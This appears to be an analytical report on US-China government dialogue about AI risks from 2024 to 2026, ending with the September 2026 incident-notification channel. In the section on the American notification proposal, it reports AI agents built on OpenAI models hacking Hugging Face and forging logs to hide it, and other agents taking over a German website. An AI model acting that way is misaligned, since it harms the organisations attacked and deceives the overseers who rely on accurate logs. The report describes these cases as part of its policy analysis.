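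The AI talks survived this quarrel, at least on paper. Jake Sullivan went to Beijing at the end of August, the first US national security adviser to visit since 2016, to review the Woodside commitments with Wang Yi. Three texts describe what they settled on AI:

- In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), the two sides "agreed on institutional arrangements" for a video call between regional military commanders and for a second round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time".
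- In the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan’s Meeting* (2024), they discussed "progress and next steps" on AI safety and risk. It does not mention a second round.
- Sullivan told reporters that they had discussed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks", according to the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024).

As at Woodside, the Chinese text states the commitment more firmly than the American one. But diplomats write "at an appropriate time" when they don't want to name a date. The military call, which China announced in the same sentence, took place within two weeks.

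The Americans were not pushing very hard either. In the White House's *Background Press Call on Administration Travel to China* (2024), held before the trip, an official listed AI among three areas in which the administration wanted "actual, concrete outcomes". But when a reporter in Beijing asked Sullivan what he hoped to achieve before Biden's term ended in January, he named counternarcotics, military communication and several flashpoints that the two countries would have to manage, and did not mention AI.

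### From Lima to Busan

On 2 December, sixteen days after Biden and Xi issued their human control statement, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls. It restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and added 140 organisations to its trade blacklist. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists two objectives, one of which was "slowing the PRC's development of advanced AI" that could change warfare. WorldECR (2024) reported that China lodged "serious protests".

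Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that during the transition he had urged Trump's team to "pick up that dialogue", but that they "didn't seem particularly interested" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*). There is no public record of the new administration proposing or refusing AI talks in its first year. Some government-funded researchers were still considering them. In April 2025 *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, described the results of the official talks so far as "modest".

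That same month, the two countries raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100 per cent. They later lowered the tariffs, but in October China announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

Both governments set out plans for AI diplomacy in July 2025, three days apart. Trump's AI Action Plan calls for efforts to "counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies" and for stronger controls on AI computing technology, according to ABS-CBN's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance*. The plan says such bodies promote "burdensome regulations", but Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* notes that it still calls for Americans to take part so that China does not take their place. The plan also has a section on how federal agencies should respond to AI incidents, which it treats as a domestic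 matter.

On 26 July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). A year later 29 countries signed the founding agreement for the organisation, which will be based in Shanghai (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026)). The United States was trying to limit China's influence in international bodies when Li made the proposal, and neither government's effort offered an obvious way back to talks between the two.

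Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), Xi saw "good potential" for working together on several subjects, including money laundering, AI and infectious diseases, and wanted the responsible departments to talk more. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) covers tariffs, rare earths, fentanyl and soybeans, but not AI. By China's account, then, Xi raised AI as an opportunity. Neither text mentions AI's risks or an agreement to discuss them.

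In January 2026 Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences went further, calling at Davos for the two governments to revive their AI dialogue. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. The newsletter aisafetychina reported both appeals in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Neither spoke for the government, but well-connected people like them rarely campaign abroad for something Beijing opposes, so China was probably open to an invitation by then.

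### Six explanations and two tests

Participants in the talks and people who studied them have offered several explanations for why no second round or AI line followed before 2026. Each implies something about when the two governments should have been able to agree.

| Explanation | What should follow if it was the main cause |
|---|---|
| Incompatible agendas: American worries about safety, Chinese objections to export controls | No agreement on AI while the chip dispute lasts |
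| The wrong officials at the table | Progress once technical experts lead both delegations |
| Spillover from Taiwan and trade | Talks stop when those disputes flare up and resume when they ease |
| US elections and a new administration | A pause around the 2024 election, then no talks under Trump |
| Chinese distrust of crisis links | Beijing accepts talks but refuses a hotline |
| No incident grave enough to create demand | Little progress until something frightens both governments |

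Two agreements can test these predictions. Biden and Xi agreed on the human control statement in Lima while the AI talks were stalled. In 2026, with the chip dispute still unresolved, Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue in May and an incident channel in September. Two cases are few, and the Lima statement is the weaker test because it required so little. It can show that a dispute did not block every agreement on AI, but the same dispute might still have blocked one that needed staff and rules.

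### Chips against safety

Singer argues that the two sides came to Geneva expecting different conversations. *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, an August 2024 Project Syndicate essay, says that many Chinese experts saw the American negotiating strategy as disingenuous, or as a way of locking China into second place. They thought the risks of AI were distant, while export controls were already hurting Chinese companies. Sullivan later said that the Chinese "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

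The December 2024 rules must have strengthened that suspicion. The Commerce Department justified them partly by warning that advanced AI could make it easier to build cyberweapons and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An American safety expert might raise the same dangers in a dialogue, so a Chinese official who read the announcement could reasonably conclude that talk about AI's dangers was preparation for further controls.

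Yet China kept reaching agreements with the United States despite its complaints. In Beijing in August 2024, Wang urged Sullivan to end the "suppression" of Chinese technology. Sullivan defended the American policy of "small yard, high fence", which means strict controls on a limited set of technologies. They did not settle the argument, but China agreed at that meeting to a second round of AI talks.

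The Lima statement came less than three months later. China gave up nothing by agreeing to it, and so had no concession to offer in exchange for chips. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce the statement.

This explanation, in its simple form, does not fit the 2026 agreements. In May the two countries were at an impasse over sales to China of the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Trump said the H200 had come up in his talks with Xi, along with "guardrails" for AI (The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026)). His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they had not discussed chip export controls. The two governments agreed to the dialogue without resolving the dispute. In June the US government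 extended its controls to AI models, ordering the American company Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its most capable ones. It later lifted the order for one of them. The two governments agreed on the incident channel three months after the order.

The other half of the disagreement had meanwhile narrowed. Singer writes that China had begun to invest more in AI safety, and that the Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said the tests' results were similar to his company's. If incompatible agendas held up the talks, the main problem was therefore probably Beijing's view that the dangers were remote, rather than its anger about chips. That anger does help explain why the Geneva meeting went badly.

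### The delegations and their preparation

Singer, like MacCarthy and Schonander, also blames the choice of delegates in 2024, when a Chinese diplomat met American technology officials. But according to the Project Syndicate essay, China's party leaders consider international talks on AI too important to leave to technical experts. On that view, Beijing chose its delegation to suit its aims for the meeting, and adding engineers would not have changed those aims.

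Either government could also have easily corrected a wrong choice of delegates by sending different people to a second round. The Americans who negotiated the 2026 channel worked under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who, like China's chair in Geneva, is not a technical expert on AI. Experts may be essential to making a channel work, but the two governments evidently did not need them in charge to agree on one.

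In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who handled China policy in the Obama White House, calls the 2024 meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" because the two sides had not agreed beforehand on what it was for. CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024), published seventeen days before the meeting, offers some support for this. It found that "little progress" had been made since Woodside in defining a working group.

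Better preparation would probably have produced a better meeting, as Hass argues, but the two-year gap that followed is hard to blame on poor preparation, since diplomats can prepare a meeting in a few months. The Americans had also publicly ruled out negotiating over export controls before they left for Geneva, so they knew roughly what the Chinese would ask for. More preparation might only have shown that the Chinese would not come on those terms.

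### Taiwan and tariffs

A week after Geneva, Manoj Harjani warned in an RSIS commentary that AI talks could not be fully separated from the rest of the relationship. Two months later, China suspended the arms control talks, citing Taiwan as the reason. This seemed to support his warning, but six weeks later Beijing agreed to continue the AI talks.

Beijing may have treated the arms control and AI talks differently because the AI talks were more useful to it. Arms control talks exposed China to questions about its growing nuclear arsenal, while the AI talks let it complain about chips. If so, Taiwan was a smaller factor than Beijing's public statements suggested. But in 2022 Beijing cut several contacts at once over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and a dispute on that scale might well have stopped the AI talks too.

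The effect of trade is harder to judge. The two governments did not discuss AI during the worst months of the tariff conflict, and trade filled the agenda in Busan. But the conflict also gave officials more reason to meet, and their economic teams negotiated repeatedly during 2025.

The trade truce was not enough to bring about AI talks. In Busan, Trump and Xi suspended or reduced many of the measures they had taken against each other, but five months later, at the end of March 2026, no AI talks had followed. This suggests that trade was not the main obstacle. The truce may still have been necessary, since it is hard to imagine the two presidents starting an AI dialogue in April 2025, and the channel came out of contacts between the economic teams that had kept the truce going.

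### Elections and a new administration

In August 2024, Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, thought the Chinese were "in a holding pattern" until they knew who would succeed Biden (Stars and Stripes (2024)). Sullivan, in Beijing that week, said his hosts recognised that elections and transitions were "sensitive periods". An American official previewing the trip played down any link with the election, but conceded that the next administration would decide how to use the channels Biden left behind. China therefore had little reason to prepare for a series of meetings that a new president might cancel.

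Biden's approaching departure could still explain the lack of a second round, even though Xi agreed to the Lima statement when Biden had about nine weeks left in office. A published statement keeps some value after one of the leaders who agreed to it leaves office, while a second round of talks would have been worth much less without a third.

Harjani had predicted that Trump might suspend the talks in 2025. Sullivan's description of an uninterested team comes from a political opponent, but other evidence supports it. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said as late as May 2026 that there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race. The administration's own Action Plan treats China mainly as a competitor to contain.

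The change of government explains much of the silence in 2025, but not why it ended. The same president who had ignored the dialogue for more than a year agreed to restart it because his administration's priorities had changed.

### Distrust of hotlines

China has a habit of leaving crisis calls unanswered, which Freeman and McFarland attribute partly to the belief that hotlines protect bad behaviour. This habit is good evidence of how China might use an AI line, but a much weaker explanation of why there was no line before 2026, because there is no public sign that Washington offered one for China to refuse. Neither government's readouts of the Geneva talks, Sullivan's visit to Beijing or the Lima meeting mention a proposal for an AI hotline.

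Beijing's behaviour in this period was also less hostile to such links than the explanation suggests. In August 2024 it accepted the call between military commanders. In September 2026, when Washington did propose a way to give notice of AI incidents, China agreed within days that there should be one.

Some Chinese scholars had publicly favoured the idea by then. In May 2026 Cai Cuihong of Fudan University included incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning among suitable subjects for cooperation, according to aisafetychina. She added that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk rules that the United States had written alone. She wanted a channel but distrusted American control over the rules, and that distrust would cause trouble once the two sides had to define an incident.

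### Nothing had gone wrong yet

The Project Syndicate essay predicted in 2024 that dialogue might increase "in the face of crises", as it had after the Cuban missile crisis, or once AI's risks began to materialise. This explanation fits the timing of 2026 better than any other. On 7 April Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. Within about five weeks, the two governments were exploring an AI channel. The truce was already months old, the chip dispute continued and both presidents were still in office. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese leaders' "level of urgency" had risen.

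Strictly speaking, though, Mythos was not an incident, because nobody had been attacked. A company had withheld a product because of what it might do. The explanation works only if the governments needed a danger vivid enough to worry them both, not necessarily one that had already done harm.

A shared fear may also matter more than the size of a crisis in getting the two governments to talk. The 2023 balloon dispute was an emergency, but each side blamed the other, and Beijing refused to talk. By contrast, a model that could break into anyone's computers threatened Chinese banks as well as American ones.

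Lack of demand does not fully explain what happened before 2026. China agreed to a second round in August 2024, and Xi agreed to the human control statement that November, though nothing very frightening had happened by then. Governments do hold talks without a scare, but they arrange them more slowly and let them lapse more quickly.

### Two gaps, with different causes

China held up further talks until Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and the United States held them up after that. Under Biden, the Americans said they wanted another round, and China agreed in principle but set no date. Under Trump, Washington showed no interest, although Xi was mildly encouraging about AI cooperation.

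The most likely causes of the delay in the first eight months are that Beijing thought the extreme risks were remote and that it wanted to wait for the US election. These look the same from outside because either would lead a government to prefer "an appropriate time". A victory for Kamala Harris would have helped to tell them apart, because if China had still put off the second round in 2025, the election could not have been the reason.

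For the period from 2025, the strongest explanations are the new administration's priorities and the lack of an alarming event. The two overlap almost completely, because officials who see no urgent danger give little priority to talks about it. Trade probably made talks even less likely by taking up the time of the officials who dealt with China, but the public evidence does not show how much. American records of any Chinese request for talks in 2025, and Chinese records of any preparation for the second round, would help clarify the causes, but neither government has released them.

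Neither the choice of delegates nor Chinese distrust of hotlines was a main cause. The chip dispute made the talks unpleasant and gave China a reason to doubt American motives, but the two governments still reached agreements during the dispute in 2024 and 2026.

A simpler explanation for the lack of an AI line before 2026 may be that nobody with the power to create one seems to have asked for it. A second round on the Geneva model would have been another exchange of views rather than a line, though it might eventually have led to a proposal for one.

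### What Track 2 kept going

Scholars and former officials continued to meet while their governments did not. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security for about seven years, under both Trump administrations and Biden's. The talks in Thailand in May 2024 were part of another continuing series, according to DefenseScoop.

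David Edelman of MIT, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, gives two practical reasons for unofficial talks. Outsiders have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of one problem, which officials rarely do. Governments can also disown what outsiders propose, so participants can try out ideas that would be risky for an official to raise. Hass, his colleague in the dialogue, says progress has been "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and occasional sudden advances.

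An incident channel was among the ideas in circulation. In May 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who spoke alongside Edelman at a UN conference in Geneva that summer, recommended "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents" and joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. Four months later the governments agreed on a channel. No one has shown that they got this from Track 2, and the idea is obvious enough that they may have thought of it themselves.

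Project Syndicate's essay goes further and claims that Track 2 talks can do "most of the heavy lifting" on specific problems. Its main example, China's action against fentanyl producers, is a poor one because, by the essay's own account, the unofficial talks and police cooperation came after Biden and Xi had made a political agreement. The essay also says that few people in China's technology sector now dare to contradict national policy, which limits how freely Chinese participants can explore alternatives.

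Unofficial (Track 2) contacts could not replace contact between the governments. In 2020, such contacts alerted the Pentagon to Beijing's fears of an attack, but calming those fears took a call from General Milley.

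## How the talks resumed in 2026

The first public sign of new talks came on 24 April 2026, when a US Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda for Trump's visit to Beijing in May. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, the official expected the two sides to discuss AI safety and threats from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal hackers. Anthropic had announced its Mythos model on 7 April.

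On 6 May the Wall Street Journal reported that both governments were considering regular talks. These might cover AI models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools, according to The Decoder's summary, *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*. The two governments were also discussing a hotline. Bessent led the American side. Beijing had not yet named his counterpart, although Liao Min, a vice finance minister, had taken part so far, according to Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson had no information to give when a reporter asked about it the next day.

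### Mythos, the banks and Chinese models

The Treasury worried that Mythos could be used to attack banks, because the model could reportedly turn the software flaws it found into working attacks very quickly. Bessent met the heads of America's largest banks to discuss the banks' weaknesses, and was alarmed enough to recommend inside the administration that the government review future models before release, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. By mid-May his department was working with the 11 largest banks to fix their software.

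The Americans were also worried about China's models. Officials previewing the summit told reporters on 10 May that the two governments needed "a channel of communication" to avoid conflicts arising from the use of advanced AI (Hunnicutt and Bose 2026, *Trump and China's Xi set for talks*). One official added that its form was "yet to be determined".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought Chinese companies might be only six to twelve months behind Mythos. Most of them publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so anyone can download and run them. American officials saw this as a particular danger, according to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*. Keeping Mythos away from criminals would achieve little if they could soon get a Chinese equivalent for free.

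### What Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing

Trump and Xi held their talks on 14 and 15 May. Two days later, the White House published a fact sheet that covers aircraft, beef, soybeans and rare earths but does not mention AI. In it, the White House calls two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, the "cornerstone" of the agreement.

The official announcement on AI came from Beijing on 19 May. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said the two leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date or agenda and did not mention emergencies.

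The Americans confirmed the talks only in interviews. Bessent told CNBC during the summit that the two sides would set up a "protocol" of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. He said the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the AI models and "roll those out to the world" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). That was unlikely to appeal to Beijing. The same day, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University published her warning that China would not be "folded passively" into American risk rules.

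Trump was less definite in the Fox News interview transcribed in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. He said it was hard to put on guardrails "when we are competing with each other", but that he wanted some. Bessent, by contrast, counted the planned AI talks among the summit's three "most important achievements", according to aisafetychina. Oddly, the fact sheet left out the talks. Perhaps the White House thought there was too little to announce, since the two sides had not settled who would meet or when.

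Bessent said the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen.

### From diplomats to trade negotiators

In July, five people familiar with the plans said that the two governments would hold AI talks in September, probably before Xi's visit to Washington (Chen, 2026, *Exclusive-US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*). Four of them said that Bessent would lead the American side. China was still deciding which ministries to send. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that by early September the possible leaders of China's delegation included Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs the trade talks with Bessent, and Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates Chinese policy on technology, AI and chips and sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's seven-member top body.

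Chen's sources expected a meeting solely on AI in mid-September. In one version of Chen's story, a Treasury spokesperson said no meeting was planned, while another version said the two sides "may meet in October". In the end, AI and tariffs were both on the agenda on 20 September, in the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations.

JPMorgan lent space at its New York headquarters for the meeting because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of midtown Manhattan. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met with He and Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that lower-level teams continued the talks on Monday. The Chinese state news agency's account of Sunday's talks, published in China Daily, has one short sentence on AI.

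Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua had described the 2024 Geneva meeting as the first of the intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Both descriptions are accurate, because the ministry was counting only meetings under the trade mechanism. But its count made New York the start of a new series rather than the second round that China had agreed to in August 2024. The foreign ministry, which chaired China's delegation in Geneva, had announced the new dialogue in May, but the commerce ministry reported on the meeting.

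Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) explains the change of forum. After many rounds of negotiation, the trade teams had the more frequent and stable channel. Bessent was also an obvious choice for Washington because he already ran the talks with He and was dealing with Mythos through the banks. Once Bessent was in charge, protocol made He the expected counterpart.

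### What a trade forum gains and risks

The new forum involved much more senior officials. In Geneva, one official each from the US National Security Council and the State Department had met the head of a foreign ministry department. In New York, a treasury secretary met a vice premier, and both could presumably get quick answers from their presidents. The trade teams also met often. They had completed eight rounds, while the Geneva dialogue held only one, and tariffs would give them reasons to meet even when neither government was worried about AI.

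The main risk is that negotiators will trade AI safety for something else. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on chips and the equipment to make them, but the Fudan scholars had predicted in May that the trade teams would draw the dialogue towards export controls and other trade questions. The tariff truce and China's suspension of its rare-earth controls were both due to end on 10 November, which made such a trade more tempting. If Chinese negotiators offered an extra year of rare earths in return for the Americans no longer asking how Chinese companies test their models, a treasury secretary might find that hard to refuse, and the public might never hear about it.

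The reverse trade, in which China would promise more safety work in return for chips, would probably achieve little, though it might look better. In July, Sheehan (2026) argued in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that safety work requires a sustained wish to solve the problem and would fail as a "half-hearted concession". He thought Washington should walk away if chips were all that Chinese officials wanted.

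During the May summit, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Bessent said he knew nothing about the clearances and that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department. He could not trade away chips on his own authority, which gave some protection against a casual swap, although Trump could order one.

The trade forum was also short of relevant expertise. None of the four principals in New York was an AI specialist or had authority to speak for a military. One of Chen's sources had said in July that China wanted technical discussions rather than political ones, but neither government has said who was on the lower-level teams. The accounts of the New York session do not mention autonomous weapons, which had been a possible topic in May.

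### The American notification proposal

Washington's stated reasons for talking changed considerably between April and September:

| Date in 2026 | What the talks were for, according to US officials or press reports |
|---|---|
| 24 April | Coordinating on AI safety and threats from non-state actors |
| 6 May | Unexpected behaviour by AI models, autonomous weapons, attacks by non-state actors |
| 10 May | A channel to avoid conflicts over the use of AI |
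| 14 May | Best practices to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| 4 September | Monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, sharing information between AI companies, complaints about copied models |
| 20 September | Warning each other of AI incidents that affect national security |

Bessent had spoken in May mainly about people misusing AI. By September there were also well-publicised cases of AI systems causing harm without anyone telling them to. In July nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face and forged logs to try to hide it. OpenAI and outside researchers described the attack in late August. On 4 September Reuters reported that other OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for AI agents.

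In New York, Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a way to communicate rather than a treaty, and said it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency". Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Fox News that the "key thing" was "avoiding shared risks", according to Dominican Republic Post's *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch* (2026). Neither man publicly explained what would trigger a notification.

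The Americans had earlier suggested that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. This could have made the warnings faster, because a company would probably notice a runaway agent before its government did. It is unclear whether the proposal still included this idea by 20 September.

Both OpenAI cases involved American models, so Washington would probably have had more to report than Beijing at first. That may have made the proposal easier for China to accept, but China did not publicly accept or reject it that weekend. The two sides agreed only to meet again about AI, without setting a date. Reports differ on whether the Chinese spoke to the press. Stanciuc quotes Li calling the talks "not bad", but according to the Dominican Republic Post, He and Li left without speaking to reporters.

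Trump had not approved the proposal either. On 21 September, three days before he was due to meet Xi, *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* (Lawrence and Nitzberg, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the decision was his. He had been resisting calls to slow AI development, arguing that this would help China catch up. But he could approve the mechanism without changing that position, because warning another government about an incident doesn't require anyone to slow down.

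### The case against talking

Many Americans thought the talks were a mistake or a waste of time. Two weeks before the summit, Thorbecke (2026) described the prevailing assumption in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* as being that cooperation with Beijing on frontier AI risks was impossible.

Some critics feared that China would use the talks to catch up by pleading that it was behind and asking for special treatment, as they believed it had when it joined the World Trade Organization. Chris McGuire, a former NSC official, accepted that dialogue could help relations but wanted the United States to keep tightening export controls. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he also wanted safety agreements that would put some limits on China's AI and "modest constraints" on America's. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, thought that technology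 talks with China had long involved plenty of process but achieved little of substance.

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who favours the talks, concedes part of this. He says either government might want to talk and do nothing, because a meeting makes it look responsible and postpones binding rules. He also points out that Xi's 2015 promise that China would not steal trade secrets by hacking did not last long.

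More specific doubts concerned how safely China was developing AI. Sheehan notes that safety research on the most advanced models is newer there than in the United States. American officials also accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. In an April memo, the White House said that those doing this deliberately removed the original model's security protections. In June, Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model.

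China could reply, as some of its experts had in 2024, that its law was stricter, though its earliest rules were mostly about controlling information online. American reviews of new models were still voluntary, and as of early September the government had not published the criteria for them. Singer told Reuters that the Chinese side worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. The worry was reasonable, since OpenAI's agents had broken into another company that summer.

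Sheehan replies to the sceptics that talks don't require trust. The Americans need not believe a Chinese official who claims to take a risk seriously, but a long conversation will usually reveal whether anyone has thought about the problem. This is a good argument for meeting, but it offers less support for a notification system, which works only if a government is willing to report its own embarrassing failures.

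Kimmel also asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for an AI dialogue. The seven former US officials gave better than even odds of progress to only two topics, nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The other six, from Track 2 talks and AI safety work, were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the former officials' pessimism deserves some weight because all seven had taken part in official talks with China.

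### Had Beijing changed its mind?

Just before the May summit, Singer argued that concern about extreme risks was "no longer one-sided". His main example, the Shanghai AI Lab's safety tests, is better evidence of concern among Chinese researchers than within the government.

Better evidence appeared around the start of September, when China's internet regulator publicly warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks". The same agency had sent officials to the 2024 talks in Geneva, where the Chinese delegation reportedly dismissed loss of control as academic. In May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank in Beijing, had argued that loss of control could create nuclear, biological and financial dangers. It cited Mythos as a sign of how fast AI was advancing.

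According to three of Chen's sources, Chinese officials also kept telling the Americans that the AI talks were important and wanted the talks to be a major result of the September summit. This is good evidence that Beijing wanted the meeting but weaker evidence of fear, because China also gains prestige when Washington treats it as one of two AI superpowers.

Other evidence suggests the change was limited. Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose writer takes part in Track 2 talks, said in early May that Chinese policymakers and companies were still mainly concerned with chip restrictions, content rules and copyright. Sullivan thought the Chinese remained less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match human abilities. In July analysts listed Beijing's priorities for the talks as Mythos, how Washington would control the release of later models, and whether it would restrict Chinese ones. All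 three depend on what the United States does. China's leaders may have become much more afraid of American AI without worrying much more about their own.

Official statements are also hard to interpret. When Xi called in July for "secure and controllable" AI, he could have meant safe for its users or safe from foreign interference. In September China signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed text that discourages AI-specific rules. China has more such rules than any other country, so signing a general statement evidently doesn't commit Beijing to much.

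A decision that required a sacrifice would be more convincing. Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities were considering, but had not yet adopted, limits on foreign access to the country's most powerful models because of concerns about Mythos's hacking potential. Such limits would lose Chinese companies customers and fit badly with Xi's message at an AI conference in Shanghai that month, where he presented China as the leading champion of open-source AI, according to Quartz (2026).

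Beijing had probably become more worried about AI-enabled hacking, and at least one important agency was now willing to warn about loss of control. There is little evidence that Xi shared the American fear of a runaway superintelligence. But concern about hacking alone would be enough reason to want a notification system, since any government would want to know if another country's AI agents were inside its power grid.

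## The AI incident channel agreed in September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed on the channel during Xi's state visit, less than a week after the New York talks. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September, and China published its official text on Saturday. Each text covers the dialogue and the channel in three short sentences, only one of which is about the channel.

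### The September texts

Both governments wrote that they had agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents, but neither claimed that it already existed. The Americans did say that the two countries had "established" the dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that some people had likened the channel to a Cold War "red telephone". He added that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it, or what kinds of notice each side would give. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House did not define an incident.

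The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (SI), according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But China's text and the announcement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) both use "AI" throughout, so China has not adopted the new name in public.

The name mostly reflects Trump's taste, but it could cause trouble when officials have to define an incident. The term "AI incident" would cover a mistake by an ordinary chatbot, such as the false report that nearly led American troops to board a Chinese cargo ship, but "SI incident", read literally, would not.

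The difference in dates matters less. The American wording, "by November", would have allowed the next exchange to take place in October, unlike the Chinese "in November". Under both, the deadline was 30 November.

In the following days, officials on both sides set limits on what the agreement meant. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote on X that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. On 28 September, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the ministry's Guo Jiakun said the UN should be the main channel for global AI governance, though China was willing to keep talking to the United States.

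The two governments disagree about global governance, but a narrow warning link is compatible with both positions. Kratsios's view might still make Washington reluctant to accept a binding rule on what it must report.

### Bessent's speech in November

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest public description of the plan so far, at a gala dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The table compares his remarks with the September texts. It draws on The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) and on the summary of the speech in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

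| Point | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September | Bessent, 10 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the dialogue | exchange views on risks and benefits | the same | guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding" |
| Incidents covered | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" | serious incidents involving a country's own models |
| Speed of warning | nothing | nothing | prompt, with no deadline |
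| Testing before release | nothing | nothing | exchange best practices for testing advanced models |
| Human judgment | nothing | nothing | exchange best practices for keeping it "firmly in command" |
| Staff, replies and follow-up | nothing | nothing | nothing |

Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish the channel, but he said only that they "expect" to exchange best practices on testing and human judgment. The United States therefore had these two subjects on its agenda, but there is no public sign that China had accepted them. EconoTimes noted a week later that China's public summary listed neither.

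China's state news agency also left out the warning channel, testing and human judgment when it reported the speech. In *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), Bessent describes a new dialogue on artificial intelligence to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. The omissions may not reflect a policy, since the article is short and covers several speakers, and China had already announced the channel in September. But they fit the pattern of Woodside and Lima, where China's main readouts contained less about the dangers of AI than the American ones.

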